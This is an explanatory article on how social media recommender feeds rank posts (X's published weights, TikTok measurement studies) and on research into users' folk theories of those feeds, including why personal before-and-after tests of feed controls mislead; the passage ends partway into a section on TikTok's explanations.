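# How ordinary users understand and try to steer the algorithms that choose what they see

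## How a feed decides what to show and what the user can see of it

A feed is the stream of posts, videos or songs that a platform's software, called a recommender system, selects and orders for one user. Social media platforms used to show people posts from their own contacts, newest first. Most now rank posts by predicting what each user will do with them, and TikTok, the short-video app, relies on such predictions almost entirely. TikTok reports more than a billion users. The hundred users who shared their viewing records for *Counting How the Seconds Count* (Masood, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) saw 332 videos on an average day.

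Many people try to influence a feed that may show them 332 videos a day. They skip, like, linger on purpose, press "Not interested" and, more recently, type requests in ordinary language. Whether any of this works depends on how the software turns behaviour into a ranking. The general design of these systems is public knowledge. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) rightly disputes outsiders' frequent assumption that they are too complicated to understand. The numbers one platform uses this month, and their effect on one person's feed, are much harder to find out.

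### From millions of items to one screen

A large platform cannot run its best model on every item it holds, so it narrows the selection in steps. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) describes four, following an outline by Thorburn, Bengani and Stray. First, moderation software removes or flags items that break the platform's rules. A fast, rough search then gathers perhaps 500 candidates that might interest the user, and a ranking model scores each one. Finally, a re-ranking step adjusts the list as a whole, for instance by breaking up a run of posts by the same creator.

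X, formerly Twitter, is the best-documented real case because it published a large part of its code in August 2026. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog walk-through whose writer traced the code with the help of AI, describes how the system handles a single request. It gathers a few thousand posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from a search across the rest of the platform. Scoring narrows these to 50, and 35 reach the screen. The other 15 are spares, since X runs its visibility checks after ranking and some posts will fail. X applies 26 fewer of these checks to posts from accounts the user follows, so it can show a post to an account's followers while hiding it from other users.

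The central step is prediction. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Shape Your Feed*, engineers at Meta, write it as:

ŷ = f(v, H, E)

Here v is the item, H the user's past behaviour, E the current context (such as the time of day) and f the trained model. The output ŷ estimates engagement, such as the probability that the user will click. In other words, the model estimates how people like this user responded to posts like this one. Platforms also use age, location, language and social ties, but Brown reports that behavioural history matters most.

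The system learns from the user's actions at two speeds. A new like or a long pause enters H and can change the next batch of candidates. More slowly, the company retrains f on everyone's behaviour, which can shift the predictions even for a user who has done nothing new. Even the quick route can be delayed on X, which keeps a pool of scored posts for three minutes. Someone who presses a few buttons and refreshes at once may therefore get posts that were scored before those actions.

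### The score

The ranking model makes several predictions about each post, and the platform has to boil them down to one number. The usual method is a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability of one action, and each w is the weight the company gives that action. For example, an invented platform might count only two actions, with a weight of 1 for a like and 0.5 for watching to the end.

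| | Chance of a like | Chance of a full watch | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Post A | 10% | 60% | (1 × 0.10) + (0.5 × 0.60) = 0.40 |
| Post B | 20% | 30% | (1 × 0.20) + (0.5 × 0.30) = 0.35 |

Post A goes first, although the user is twice as likely to like post B. If the company halves the weight on a full watch, to 0.25, post A's score drops to 0.25 and post B's to 0.275, so B goes first even though the user's tastes and behaviour haven't changed. The order flips at a weight of one third.

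Real formulas have more terms, some of them negative. The simplified formula that Brown reproduces gives a like a weight of 1, a comment 3 and a share 10, then subtracts ten times the probability that the item is clickbait. X's ranking model predicts about sixty things per post. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, it weights a like at 0.5, a reply at 5, copying the link at 20 and reporting the post at minus 234.

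Even with the code available to read, people commonly misread that last number. They divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. But the weight multiplies the predicted probability that *this viewer* will report the post, not the number of reports already made. If the model puts that probability at one in ten thousand, the report term subtracts 0.0234 from the score, about what a 4.7% chance of a like would add. Reports are rare, so the weight has to be very large for the term to matter.

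After adding up a post's score, X may reduce it. An author's second post in the batch keeps 62.5% of its score and the third about 44%; later posts keep less, but at least 25%. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75%, and so do replies and reposts from accounts the user does follow.

Companies set the weights in their feeds to raise session length, return visits and engagement (measured activity such as watching, liking, commenting or sharing), because they can sell that attention to advertisers, according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. They also penalize clickbait and fake accounts, which shows that engagement is not their only aim. A feed can raise engagement without giving people what they say they want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, a study of Twitter, found that users did not prefer the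 political tweets the algorithm picked for them.

### What counts as a signal

An implicit signal is behaviour from which the system infers a user's preference, such as how long they watch a video or whether they skip it. An explicit signal is an action the user takes to tell the system something, such as pressing "Not interested" or typing a request. Researchers usually class likes and follows as explicit because they are deliberate, but a person may like a video only to encourage a friend who made it.

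Implicit signals are far more plentiful than explicit ones, because every video a user sees produces a watch time, but most never get a like from that user. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) compared TikTok users by how personalised their feeds were. Users in the most personalised quarter liked 14% of the videos they saw, compared with 3% in the least personalised quarter.

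Implicit signals are ambiguous. A long watch can mean that the user enjoyed the video, was disgusted by it or left the phone playing. For roughly that reason, Masood and colleagues excluded every view that lasted more than three times the length of the video. Explicit signals have a different weakness. Xu and colleagues point out that pressing "Show less" doesn't reveal whether the user objects to the topic, the creator or the tone. Their formula for the standard feed also has no separate term for what the user would say if asked, and a button press goes into H with everything else.

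### Known interests and new ones

A system that served only established interests could not discover others. Engineers therefore distinguish exploitation, recommending items that fit what the system has already inferred about the user, from exploration, showing an item to see how the user responds. X's code includes an exploration step that can lift one little-seen post by a small account to around the fifteenth place in the feed. An odd item may therefore not reflect anything the system has inferred about the user.

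The best-known estimate of how much of a feed is exploitation comes from Vombatkere and colleagues. They used records of 9.2 million video views from 347 TikTok users, who had obtained their own data under European privacy law and donated it. The estimate covers the first thousand recommendations to each of the 220 users who had at least that many. They labelled a video as exploitation if it was linked in certain ways to something earlier in the feed. For example, it might come from the same creator as one of the previous 50 videos, or share a hashtag with a recent video that the user had liked or watched to the end.

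A little over half the videos qualified, but some links arise by chance. When the researchers shuffled videos between users, which should destroy any personalisation, about 20% still qualified. Allowing for this, they estimated that 30% to 50% of videos reflected users' inferred interests.

This is a reasonable estimate of something outsiders cannot observe directly, but it relies heavily on hashtags. It counts a video as exploration if the video shares no hashtag or creator with earlier ones, even if TikTok had a good reason to choose it. Hashtags can also make unrelated videos look related. Masood and colleagues show two videos tagged #reddye, one about hair and the other about food colouring.

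There are newer measurements, but none repeats the 2024 method exactly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) reports a sock-puppet audit, in which researchers script the behaviour of accounts they control and compare the resulting feeds. In January and February 2025, the researchers gave accounts set interests, such as pets, food and gaming, and about 36% of the recommended videos carried a matching hashtag. That figure falls inside the earlier range, but I would not read it as confirmation.

 

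The 36% is not adjusted for chance matches. The list included tags as broad as "fun" and "love", and a tag counted as a match even if it only appeared inside a longer one, so "cat" would also match "education".

The two studies differ on which signals matter most. Vombatkere and colleagues (2024) found that liking and following drove personalisation, while Mosnar and colleagues (2025) found that watching did. Both results have weaknesses. The 2024 study used likes and follows to decide which videos to label as exploitation, so part of the link between liking and personalisation comes from the labelling itself. In the 2025 audit, most of the likes and follows made through TikTok's website were missing from the data TikTok later supplied, and the recommender may have ignored them.

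Masood and colleagues avoided hashtags altogether. They used an AI model to compare the videos themselves and sorted them into 100 groups by content. On a given day TikTok recommended videos from about 52 groups, but users spent half their watching time on just five. About four of those five were different the next day, and over six months a user's top five groups took up only 22% of the time. A feed can evidently be narrow today and broad over half a year, which no single percentage will capture. (Watching time also reflects what users chose to sit through, and the data predate TikTok's change of ownership in the United States in January 2026.)

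### What stays out of sight

Users normally see the items a feed selects but not the weights used to rank them. In 2023, Twitter became the first major platform to publish its engagement formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*. X, formerly Twitter, released code again in January 2026. Engadget reported in *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) that researchers complained the code offered little help to anyone trying to understand the feed.

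The August release disclosed much more, including the weights. A new settings page also lets people who post regularly download a file showing whether X has labelled their account or posts. Readers of Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* objected that no outsider can check whether the published code is the code X runs. The published code may also go out of date quickly. By 20 October, Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* had reported two more changes to the ranking.

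Users also cannot see which posts were left out. If a friend's post is missing, they cannot tell whether it broke a rule, scored too low or was never considered. They cannot see other people's feeds either, so they have little way of knowing whether a video was shown to half the country or to a few thousand people with similar habits.

The hardest thing for users to see is the feed they would have had if they had acted differently. Suppose someone likes three cooking videos on Monday and gets more cooking on Tuesday. The likes may have caused the change, but cooking may also have been popular that day, or the system may have been trying out new topics. Mosnar and colleagues ran two accounts that behaved identically at the same time. On a measure of hashtag overlap, the two feeds scored only 10% against each other, while videos within a single account's feed scored about 20%. If identical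 behaviour produces feeds that different, one person's before-and-after comparison is weak evidence about what caused a change.

People still try to explain how their feeds work. Researchers call such an explanation a folk theory, meaning an informal, intuitive account of a technical system that a person uses to explain and predict what it does. One example is the belief that liking a video immediately brings more of the same. "Mental model" is a broader term for any working picture of a system, even if it is wrong or incomplete. TikTok's engineers also have mental models of the feed, based on far better evidence.

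How users think a feed works matters beyond their own viewing, because they are often the first to notice when it goes wrong. Lay oversight means noticing, reporting or correcting a system's faults without technical training or inside access. Someone who keeps getting diet videos after asking not to see them can report the problem, but cannot tell from the screen whether a ranking weight, a filter or an outdated batch of posts is causing it.

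## What people believe about how their feed works

A decade ago, many people did not know that an algorithm chose what appeared in their feeds. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois. The researchers judged that 25 of the 40 did not know that Facebook's News Feed left anything out. These participants believed that it included every post from every friend.

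To test indirectly whether participants knew their feed was filtered, the researchers asked them to imagine that a friend named Sarah had posted something all her friends could see, and to say whether it would appear in their own feed. They also asked whether participants ever missed posts, and why. Those who did not know about the filter expected to see Sarah's post, and blamed any missed posts on scrolling too fast or not visiting often enough.

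Some participants with no theory of the feed had also drawn conclusions about friends whose posts were missing from it. The researchers' tool, FeedVis, listed everything a participant's friends had posted beside the posts Facebook had shown. Eleven of the 25 discovered that they had been wrong about someone. Seven had assumed that certain friends never posted. One thought a friend with family troubles had closed her account, and another, whose remark became the paper's title, had taken a woman's silence to mean that the two of them were not close.

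Participants who knew about the filter tended to use Facebook more heavily and actively. All 15 of them posted at least occasionally, and they opened Facebook about 27 times a day on average, compared with 7 for the others, though a few very heavy users raised the higher average. Awareness was not noticeably related to years of membership or number of friends. Many participants were surprised or angry at what FeedVis showed them, but 21 of the 40 came to appreciate the filtering during the study, often after seeing that the hidden posts had little to do with them.

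The 62.5% figure is dated, and it was never a national estimate. More than half of the participants worked or studied at the University of Illinois, and even a random sample of 40 would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. The result has been repeated without these caveats. Joho the Blog (2017) reported in *[liveblog][PAIR] Karrie Karahalios*, rough notes on a talk by one of the study's authors, that only 38% of people knew in 2012 that software curated their feeds.

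Recent surveys find far more awareness. In the *Adults' media use and attitudes report 2025* from Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, 85% of internet users said they knew that algorithms tailor what they see online, up from 81% in 2023. In an earlier Norwegian survey, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, 41% reported no awareness of algorithms. These numbers do not form a trend line, because saying yes to a question about algorithms is much easier than working out, unprompted, that a feed might leave out a friend's post. Still, awareness has probably risen, if only because a feed full of strangers' videos is hard to mistake for a complete list of friends' posts.

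Knowing about algorithms has not made users content with them. The Lisbon Council's *Attitudes Towards Social Media Algorithms (2025)* covers 12- to 17-year-olds in Belgium, Italy, Poland, Portugal and Spain. Half saw practical benefits in algorithms, but 56% worried that platforms control their experience and 68% wanted more control over their feeds. *When knowing more means doing less* (2025) found that young American adults who knew more about algorithms worried more about misinformation but were less likely to correct it. This is a correlation, and the article suggests a feeling of powerlessness only as a possible explanation.

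### Ten theories about the News Feed

*First I “like” it, then I hide it* (2016), a follow-up paper by Eslami and colleagues, contains the best-known catalogue of beliefs. Like the 2015 paper, it reports on 40 Facebook users who saw their feeds through FeedVis. They are very probably the same 40, since the 2015 paper said a later report would cover its participants' theories. The table follows the account in Quartz's *Facebook’s news feed algorithm is so mysterious* and gives the expectation that goes with each belief.

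| Theory | Belief | What a believer would expect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal Engagement | Facebook favours friends the user interacts with | Commenting on a cousin's posts brings more of them |
| Global Popularity | Facebook favours posts that many people like or comment on | A much-liked post reaches people who would have missed a quiet one |
| Format | Reach depends on the type of post | In one participant's version, plain text reaches more people than a photo or video |
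| Narcissus | Facebook favours people who resemble the user | Members of the same rugby club appear more than other friends |
| Original Content | Facebook favours new material over shared material | A user's own photo travels further than one shared from another page |
| Control Panel | Settings and "hide" choices govern the feed | Hiding one daily horoscope keeps others away |
| Loud and Quiet Friends | Frequent posters take up the room | A friend who posts all day buries one who posts once a week |
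| Eye of Providence | Facebook perceives everything, by means nobody can know | The feed matches political views the user never stated |
| Fresh Blood | Facebook favours new connections | Last week's new friend appears often |
| Randomness | Chance decides | A friend's posts come and go with no pattern to find |

Most of these beliefs are compatible. A ranking score adds up many predictions, so a platform could favour close friends, popular posts and original photos at once. Participants also combined them. The participant quoted in the paper's title "liked" posts and then hid them, to show approval without hearing about the subject all the time.

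Personal Engagement is the theory that later studies keep finding on newer platforms. Decision Marketing's *Social media fans direct algorithms to a different beat* reports that 88% of daily social media users think about how their actions online affect what they are shown. A marketing magazine's survey may overstate the figure, but the belief would still be common if the true share were much lower.

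Other beliefs spread as copy-and-paste messages. From late 2017, Facebook users posted a warning that a "new algorithm" was limiting them to posts from 25 or 26 friends. They asked readers to leave a comment, which would supposedly get around the limit, and then post the warning themselves. Facebook denied the story in *No, Your News Feed Is Not Limited to Posts From 26 Friends* (2019). The number was false, but the impression of seeing only a few friends predated the message. One of Eslami and colleagues' participants had about 900 friends and felt that only 30 of them ever appeared. The suggested remedy drew on the Personal Engagement Theory, which may have made the message easier to believe.

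### Metaphors and consequences

The ten theories are about how the feed works. They don't cover whether a person sees it as a help or a nuisance, and two people who agree that likes bring more similar posts may disagree completely about that. French and Hancock (2017) studied these attitudes in *What's the Folk Theory?* by collecting metaphors for Facebook's News Feed and for Twitter.

Their first study collected metaphors from 3,375 people. The second, with 1,547 people, used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds answers which tend to go together, to group the metaphors into a few underlying theories. A third study of 1,597 people repeated the grouping and examined the attitudes associated with each theory. Four theories emerged for both platforms: the rational assistant, the unwanted observer, the transparent platform and the corporate black box.

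These samples are far larger than any interview study's, and the grouping held up in a second set of people, which is stronger evidence than most catalogues in this field have. But the four names are the researchers' own labels for statistical patterns. The factors are also dimensions, and one person can score high on several, so a user can picture the News Feed as both a useful assistant and an unwanted observer.

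In *Folk theories of algorithms*, Ytre-Arne and Moe (2020) identified five theories in open-ended answers to a representative 2019 survey of Norwegians. Each theory is a judgement about what algorithms do to people. Respondents variously saw algorithms as *confining* because they narrow what a person sees, *practical* because they help people find things, *reductive* because they represent a person with a crude profile, *intangible* because nobody can grasp what they are doing, and *exploitative* because they use people for someone else's gain.

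Earlier writing had described "digital resignation", in which people dislike data collection but give up because it seems unavoidable. Ytre-Arne and Moe concluded that the dominant feeling in Norway was closer to irritation, and they saw a small potential for political action in it. They set out to study positive and negative consequences, so the answers were, as one would expect, praise and complaint, with little about how ranking works.

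Prenga and Horneber (2025) took the five Norwegian categories to Instagram. For *User Folk Theories of Instagram's Algorithm* they interviewed 20 active users of different ages and nationalities, found all five again and added three:

- *Controllable*: users believe they can influence or manage their algorithm.
- *Representative*: a feed signals its owner's interests and identity, so that seeing someone else's feed is a way of understanding that person.
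- *Influential*: algorithms shape what people perceive, think and do.

Prenga and Horneber argue that these three are distinctive to highly personalised platforms. Their case is weakest for "controllable", which closely resembles the Personal Engagement and Control Panel theories that Facebook users described years earlier. Their study also differs from the Norwegian one in platform, year, nationality and method, any of which could have led to new answers. "Representative" is the most convincing addition, because people see a feed of recommended videos as a reflection of themselves, whereas a newsfeed of friends' posts reflects their friends.

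### Identity and emotion

Lee, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2022) use the term "algorithmic crystal" to describe how TikTok users see in their feed a self that has many sides and keeps changing. Users also recognise parts of themselves in the strangers whose videos appear, and feel brief connections with groups of people like them.

Karizat and colleagues (2021) interviewed 15 American TikTok users for *Algorithmic folk theories and identity*. The users thought a feed tailored to their personal identity could be harmful, and they believed that TikTok actively suppressed content connected with marginalised groups. They named race and ethnicity, body size and appearance, disability, class, LGBTQ identity, and political and social justice causes. The researchers called this belief the Identity Strainer Theory, because a strainer lets some things through and holds others back.

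*Why Can't Black Women Just Be?* (2025), a study of Black femme creators on TikTok, extends the idea. Its participants said the platform fits them into "controlling narratives", a term from the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins for stereotyped images that keep a group subordinate. On this account, the strainer both removes people and lets through the versions of Black womanhood that match a stereotype, so a creator can be visible and still feel misrepresented.

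These interviews are good evidence that people hold the belief and that it matters to them, but they cannot establish that TikTok suppresses anyone. A creator whose video reaches few people can see the low view count but not its cause. This uncertainty doesn't count against the theory either, because deliberate suppression would look the same to the creator.

For *Unraveling Entangled Feeds*, Milton, Runningen and colleagues (2026) held seven small design workshops with 21 people who had depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder, either diagnosed or self-diagnosed. One participant said that algorithms fail to understand "emotional weight", and the researchers built a theory of emotional mismatch around the phrase. Participants believed that the feed treats all content as emotionally equal, so a happy announcement and a messy breakup can appear one after the other. Another participant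 often saw a heavy video about mental health on first opening an app, and it affected their whole day.

Participants wanted some say over when they saw difficult material, but they did not want it removed from their feeds entirely. Other people's very specific experiences could be a comfort at the right moment.

This theory fits the general design of ranking systems rather well, because watch time is an ambiguous signal. One participant made much the same point, saying that platforms cannot tell satisfaction from rage. A company could in principle train a model to estimate mood, so the complaint applies to current feeds but not necessarily to all possible ones.

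Workshop participants believed that a feed reveals private facts about its owner, a theory called algorithmic leakage. Anyone who glances at the screen can guess from the recommendations what the owner has been watching, which is a worry for someone with a stigmatised condition. Participants also suspected that data moves between services, for example when a search for symptoms seemed to show up later in a feed.

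Participants with theories of exploitation believed that companies know their feeds are addictive and use every interaction to keep people on them. This belief affected how they saw even well-meant features. They found a platform's reminder to take a break patronising, while similar messages from creators could be helpful.

Bucher (2016) drew on tweets and interviews with 25 ordinary Facebook users to argue that people's feelings about algorithms are part of the topic. She used the term "algorithmic imaginary" for the ways people think about what algorithms are and what they should be. She argued that these ways of thinking produce moods and also help shape the algorithm. The effect on the algorithm is plausible for any system that learns from users' behaviour, because their moods can affect how they behave.

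### Place and class

Most of this research comes from North America and northern Europe. Ignacio Siles and colleagues (2020) studied Spotify users in Costa Rica and found that they understood its music recommender in two ways. Some described it as a social being that gets to know its users by watching them. Others saw it as a machine that provides good music if users train it properly. In later work, Siles argued that Costa Ricans expect recommendations to respect local values and also treat algorithmic platforms as a way into global consumer culture.

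For *They have my kundli* (2026), Pranav Malhotra interviewed 30 Indian social media users between May and August 2024. Most were upper-middle-class, and 24 were in Delhi. According to the University of Michigan's *Pranav Malhotra publishes new article on urban Indians’ beliefs about algorithms*, the study shows how social status and cultural narratives about technology influence people's understanding of algorithms. The paper's title comes from a participant who compared Instagram's predictions to a kundli, a Vedic birth chart.

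Most participants held some version of the Personal Engagement Theory. Some added that they and their friends shape each other's feeds through their activity. Others believed that Instagram uses their Google searches, their WhatsApp messages or conversations it picks up through the phone. Malhotra links the belief about friends to the value Indian culture places on interdependence, and contrasts it with the research literature, which usually treats personalisation as individual.

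That explanation may be right, but a simpler one is that participants may just have noticed something true, since platforms do use social ties in ranking. The belief also appears outside India. In Milton and colleagues' workshops, run from Minnesota, one participant thought that sharing posts caused friends to receive recommendations on the same topics, and others suspected tracking across sites. The suspicion of WhatsApp is more clearly tied to India, because so much Indian communication runs through it and Meta owns both apps.

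Several of Malhotra's participants used their knowledge of algorithms to set themselves apart from "the masses", who they thought had no idea that algorithms existed. Malhotra reads this as cultural capital, meaning knowledge that confers social standing. Participants' opinions of the platforms and their algorithms also reflected class. One business owner said Instagram had "better people" and Facebook was for the masses, and many participants thought Instagram had the better algorithm. The study did not interview the people whom participants looked down on, so it is evidence of how participants saw their own status, but not of what poorer or rural Indians know about algorithms.

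A few participants said users are fully responsible for what they see, and one linked this to karma, the idea that people's actions determine what happens to them. That remark is suggestive, but it is weak evidence for a claim about a culture. Younger participants in the same sample were more likely to say they had little control, so opinion differed by age even within one city and one class.

### What interviews can establish

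An interview study can show that a belief exists, but a list of the beliefs it found doesn't show how common each one is. If researchers interviewed 20 users at random and everyone mentioned every theory they held, a belief shared by half of all users would almost certainly come up, and one shared by only a tenth would have an 88% chance of coming up at least once. In practice the samples are not random. Milton and colleagues, for example, recruited partly from people who had taken part in earlier research, and their participants were 25 on average and mostly white.

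Interviews can also prompt people to form the theories that researchers record. Someone who has never wondered why a friend's posts are missing will usually give a reason if a researcher asks for one. The 2016 study states that participants could develop theories quickly once an interface gave them hints about the system, and some of their wording supports this. The participant quoted for the Randomness Theory began with "I'm guessing", and the one quoted for the Fresh Blood Theory was explaining why a new friend appeared in the "mostly shown" column, which existed only in FeedVis.

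In group sessions, participants can also adopt each other's ideas. Milton and colleagues ran workshops in which two to four people discussed how feeds affected their well-being. The researchers paraphrased in their notes to make participants more comfortable, so the exact wording of a remark is weaker evidence than it would be in a transcript. Malhotra kept the word "algorithm" out of the questions until near the end. Most participants brought it up first, which is decent evidence that they had not learned it from the interviewer.

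The catalogues are also hard to combine. Control Panel and "controllable" overlap but are not the same, as do the Eye of Providence, the unwanted observer and "intangible". *Algorithmic media use and algorithm literacy* (Gagrčin, Naab and Grub, 2024) found that research on people's understanding of algorithms was growing quickly but lacked a cohesive framework. The organisers of a panel discussion among researchers, *The Algorithm and the User*, described the field's methods and interpretation as still "up for debate". The large surveys mostly measure whether people know about algorithms and how they feel about them. Researchers could just as easily ask a random sample whether a comment or a long watch has more effect on their feed, or whether the platform hides posts by people like them.

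The 2016 study helps separate beliefs people would act on from passing guesses, because at the end the researchers asked participants how they would change what appeared in their feeds. According to Quartz, their answers drew on only two of the ten theories, Personal Engagement and Control Panel, and eight of the 40 participants could not think of a way to do it. Participants may have sincerely believed some of the other theories but had no use for them in this task, since a user cannot do much about chance or about what is popular with everyone else.

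## How beliefs about the feed form and change

A theory about a feed often begins with an item that seems out of place. One Instagram user told researchers about a brother whose Explore page, a feed of suggested posts, was full of cats, which made sense because he liked pictures of cats. But the page also showed him professional wrestling, and he did not know why. The user guessed that he had once liked a post featuring the wrestler John Cena.

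*How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues, 2018) reports this from one of 28 interviews with people aged 19 to 25 around a university in the American Midwest. The guess is plausible, but neither sibling could check it.

People are not always curious about why an unexpected item appears in their feed. Felaco (2025), in *Making Sense of Algorithm*, gave 50 Italian TikTok users aged 18 to 26 short stories about other users, such as a vet who normally watches videos about animal care and suddenly gets something else. Most could say that TikTok tailors videos to a person's behaviour, but few considered why the company would want to, and some said they just swipe until something better appears. Censorship could provoke more thought. One woman said she began reading about how the app moderates content after TikTok censored her post about her own body.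 People may want an explanation when the system harms them, even if they ignore a strange video.

### Where explanations come from

DeVito and colleagues asked participants how Facebook, Twitter or Instagram decides who sees the posts they publish. The interviewers wrote each factor a participant mentioned on a card, then had the participant arrange the cards to show how the platform works. They then added cards with factors from earlier research, such as location and celebrity status, and let the participant change the arrangement. Throughout, they asked where the participant's ideas came from.

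About 89% of participants drew on evidence from the platform itself, and half combined it with outside information, mostly from friends or the media. Some of the platform evidence was about what did not happen. An exchange student with most of their friends in Singapore and a few in the United States saw no sign that Instagram favoured the American ones, and concluded that location doesn't matter. Location might still matter a little, because a ranking score can give it some weight and still put a close friend in Singapore first. Another participant inferred that the content of posts must be important in the ranking because Facebook offered a "don't show me content like this" button.

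Participants filled gaps in their knowledge with assumptions about the company's motives. One thought Instagram puts celebrities near the top because it makes money from them. This participant also listed several other factors, including a boost for people who post after a long silence, and believed in that boost because their own posts seemed to get more likes after a break.

Two sources that agree about how a feed works may be little more reliable than one. One participant had noticed in high school that strangers' posts appeared when a friend had commented on them. Later a boyfriend, who had missed a particular post, explained that the feed filters by how often people like each other's posts. The participant took this as confirmation, but the boyfriend had read it on Reddit, where the writer may also have been generalising from their own feed.

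The researchers also found that participants who relied only on the platform all had above-average web skills, while those who relied only on outside information all had below-average skills. This is limited evidence because, if everyone used at least one kind of source, the percentages imply that only about three people relied on outside information alone.

### Theories built from visible hints

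Designers make most apps "seamless", hiding how they work so that people can use them without effort. A "seam" is a visible hint of what the software is doing. *First I “like” it, then I hide it* tested what happens when users see seams. Researchers interviewed Facebook users before, during and after a session with FeedVis, a tool that showed them the posts hidden from their feeds and how often each friend's posts appeared.

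People who had never suspected that a filter was choosing their posts were soon explaining how it worked and making plans based on their explanations. This suggests that many people lack a theory of the feed because they have had nothing to reason from, rather than because they can't understand it.

FeedVis showed which posts Facebook had left out, but not why. A user who found a cousin in the "rarely shown" group still had to guess the reason, and several of the ten theories could explain it. Even after the exercise, one participant could not say how to get a cousin's story into her feed. "If they told me what to do, I would do it!" she told the researchers, according to Quartz.

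Motahhare Eslami, who led the study, returned to the subject in her dissertation, *Participating and designing around algorithmic socio-technical systems* (published as Eslamimehdiabadi, 2019). She found that users of opaque systems try to add seams of their own to make an algorithm and its possible biases more visible to others. She also found that telling people more about how a review-filtering algorithm reached a decision helped them understand the decision but did not change whether they agreed with it.

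### Why a personal test misleads

Few people see a display like FeedVis, so they experiment on their own feeds. One of Felaco's participants, a soccer fan, had told TikTok that he liked sports. He noticed that he got fewer videos of other sports after scrolling quickly past them, and more soccer after watching it. His actions may well have caused the change, since skipping and watching are both implicit signals. But a test like this often appears to succeed even when the action does nothing.

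Suppose a topic fills 5% of a feed, and a user who is tired of it presses a button that has no effect at all. Each later video still has a 95% chance of being about something else. If the videos are independent of one another, the chance that none of the next 20 is on the topic is:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

So about 36% of the people who press this useless button will see nothing on the topic in their next 20 videos, and many of them will conclude that the button works. The middle column below shows how this chance falls as people watch more videos. The right-hand column gives the same chance for a button that works, but only cuts the topic from 5% of the feed to 2.5%.

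| Videos watched after pressing | Chance of seeing none if the button does nothing | Chance of seeing none if it halves the topic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 36% | 60% |
| 40 | 13% | 36% |
| 60 | 5% | 22% |
| 90 | 1% | 10% |

Twenty videos without the topic are weak evidence that the button works. Someone who began by thinking it equally likely that the button does nothing or removes the topic completely should now be about 74% confident that it works. The table also shows that a test can make a working button look broken. A button that halves how often a topic appears will usually still let through at least one video on it within 40, and the user may then decide that the button doesn't work.

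People also tend to press the button when the feed is likely to improve anyway, which can make the button seem to work. If a topic makes up 5% of the feed, a run of 20 videos contains one on that topic on average, and a user is more likely to lose patience after seeing three. Even if the button does nothing, there is a 92% chance that the next 20 videos will contain fewer than three.

Real feeds make this problem worse because videos on the same topic tend to come in clumps rather than independently. A clumped topic leaves longer gaps than an evenly scattered one with the same average frequency. Masood and colleagues also found that interests change from one day to the next, so users can mistakenly credit a change in their feed to whatever they did in between.

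Liking a video is perhaps the most common way users test the feed for themselves. *Quantifying TikTok Using Vision Language Models* (Masood, Kannan and colleagues, 2026), the slides for the same project, compares the videos before and after a like to see whether the feed moves towards the liked video. The videos before the like were already similar to it, so users were liking the kind of video TikTok was already showing them. Someone who only starts paying attention after the like will easily get cause and effect the wrong way round.

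The slides go further and conclude that likes "do not influence the future". That is too strong for this kind of data, because nobody knows what those feeds would have contained without the likes. A like might have kept a topic from fading. The comparison still undermines the user's own before-and-after test.

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) found in *When 'For You' Isn't for You* that TikTok's "Not interested" button does have an effect, although unwanted topics can return. A person who decides that the button works after seeing 20 videos without the unwanted topic is right, but they would have seen much the same videos if the button did nothing.

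Some users test their beliefs about the feed systematically. *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms* (DeVito, 2021) describes a Facebook user who suspected that the "love" reaction had a different effect from an ordinary like, and recruited nine friends to test this. The ten of them chose five people outside their circle, five pages and five groups that they all followed. Three people only liked posts from these sources, three only "loved" them, three reacted as they normally would and one did not react. They charted how often the posts appeared and found that "loving" them increased the frequency.

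This test has most of what a solo test lacks, including comparison groups and a written count. Three people per group is very few when every feed has its own history, and a friend who has agreed to "love" a post may also spend longer looking at it. But the design is sound, and it would be a decent experiment with a few hundred participants.

### What other people add

People who earn money from their posts can lose income when they guess wrong about the algorithm, so they compare notes. The media scholar Sophie Bishop (2019), who studied beauty vloggers on YouTube, calls this "algorithmic gossip", meaning the theories and strategies about recommender systems that creators share to stay visible. Bishop takes this gossip seriously as a way for people without access to the system to learn about it. DeVito cites similar work on Instagram influencers, who work together to try to spot changes to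 the ranking, and on Airbnb hosts and Etsy sellers, who do much the same for their search results.

Ordinary users get their tips more casually. One of Felaco's participants, bored with repetitive videos, read on a blog that he could refresh his TikTok feed, tried it and reported more variety.

Gossip could in principle make up for the small samples in personal tests, since a thousand people who each watch 20 videos have watched 20,000 between them. But this only works if people report failures as well as successes. If a thousand people press the useless button from the earlier example, about 360 of them will see the topic disappear. If those 360 post about their success and the other 640 say nothing, a newcomer will find hundreds of people who tried the trick independently and got the same result.

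One rumour held that Facebook showed people posts from only about two dozen friends. Posts spreading it asked friends to comment, which the writer of one version reproduced by Snopes, the fact-checking site, calls "a simple check". No result could count against the rumour, because few replies would suggest that the limit was real and many would suggest that commenting had overcome it. Comments also affect the ranking, so the check changes what it is supposed to measure.

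### What the company tells its users

Users who want a better explanation of their feed can look to the company itself, and some platforms now give reasons for the posts they recommend. Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) checked TikTok's reasons in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*. They ran automated accounts, which let them compare the reasons TikTok gave for its videos with exactly what each account had done.

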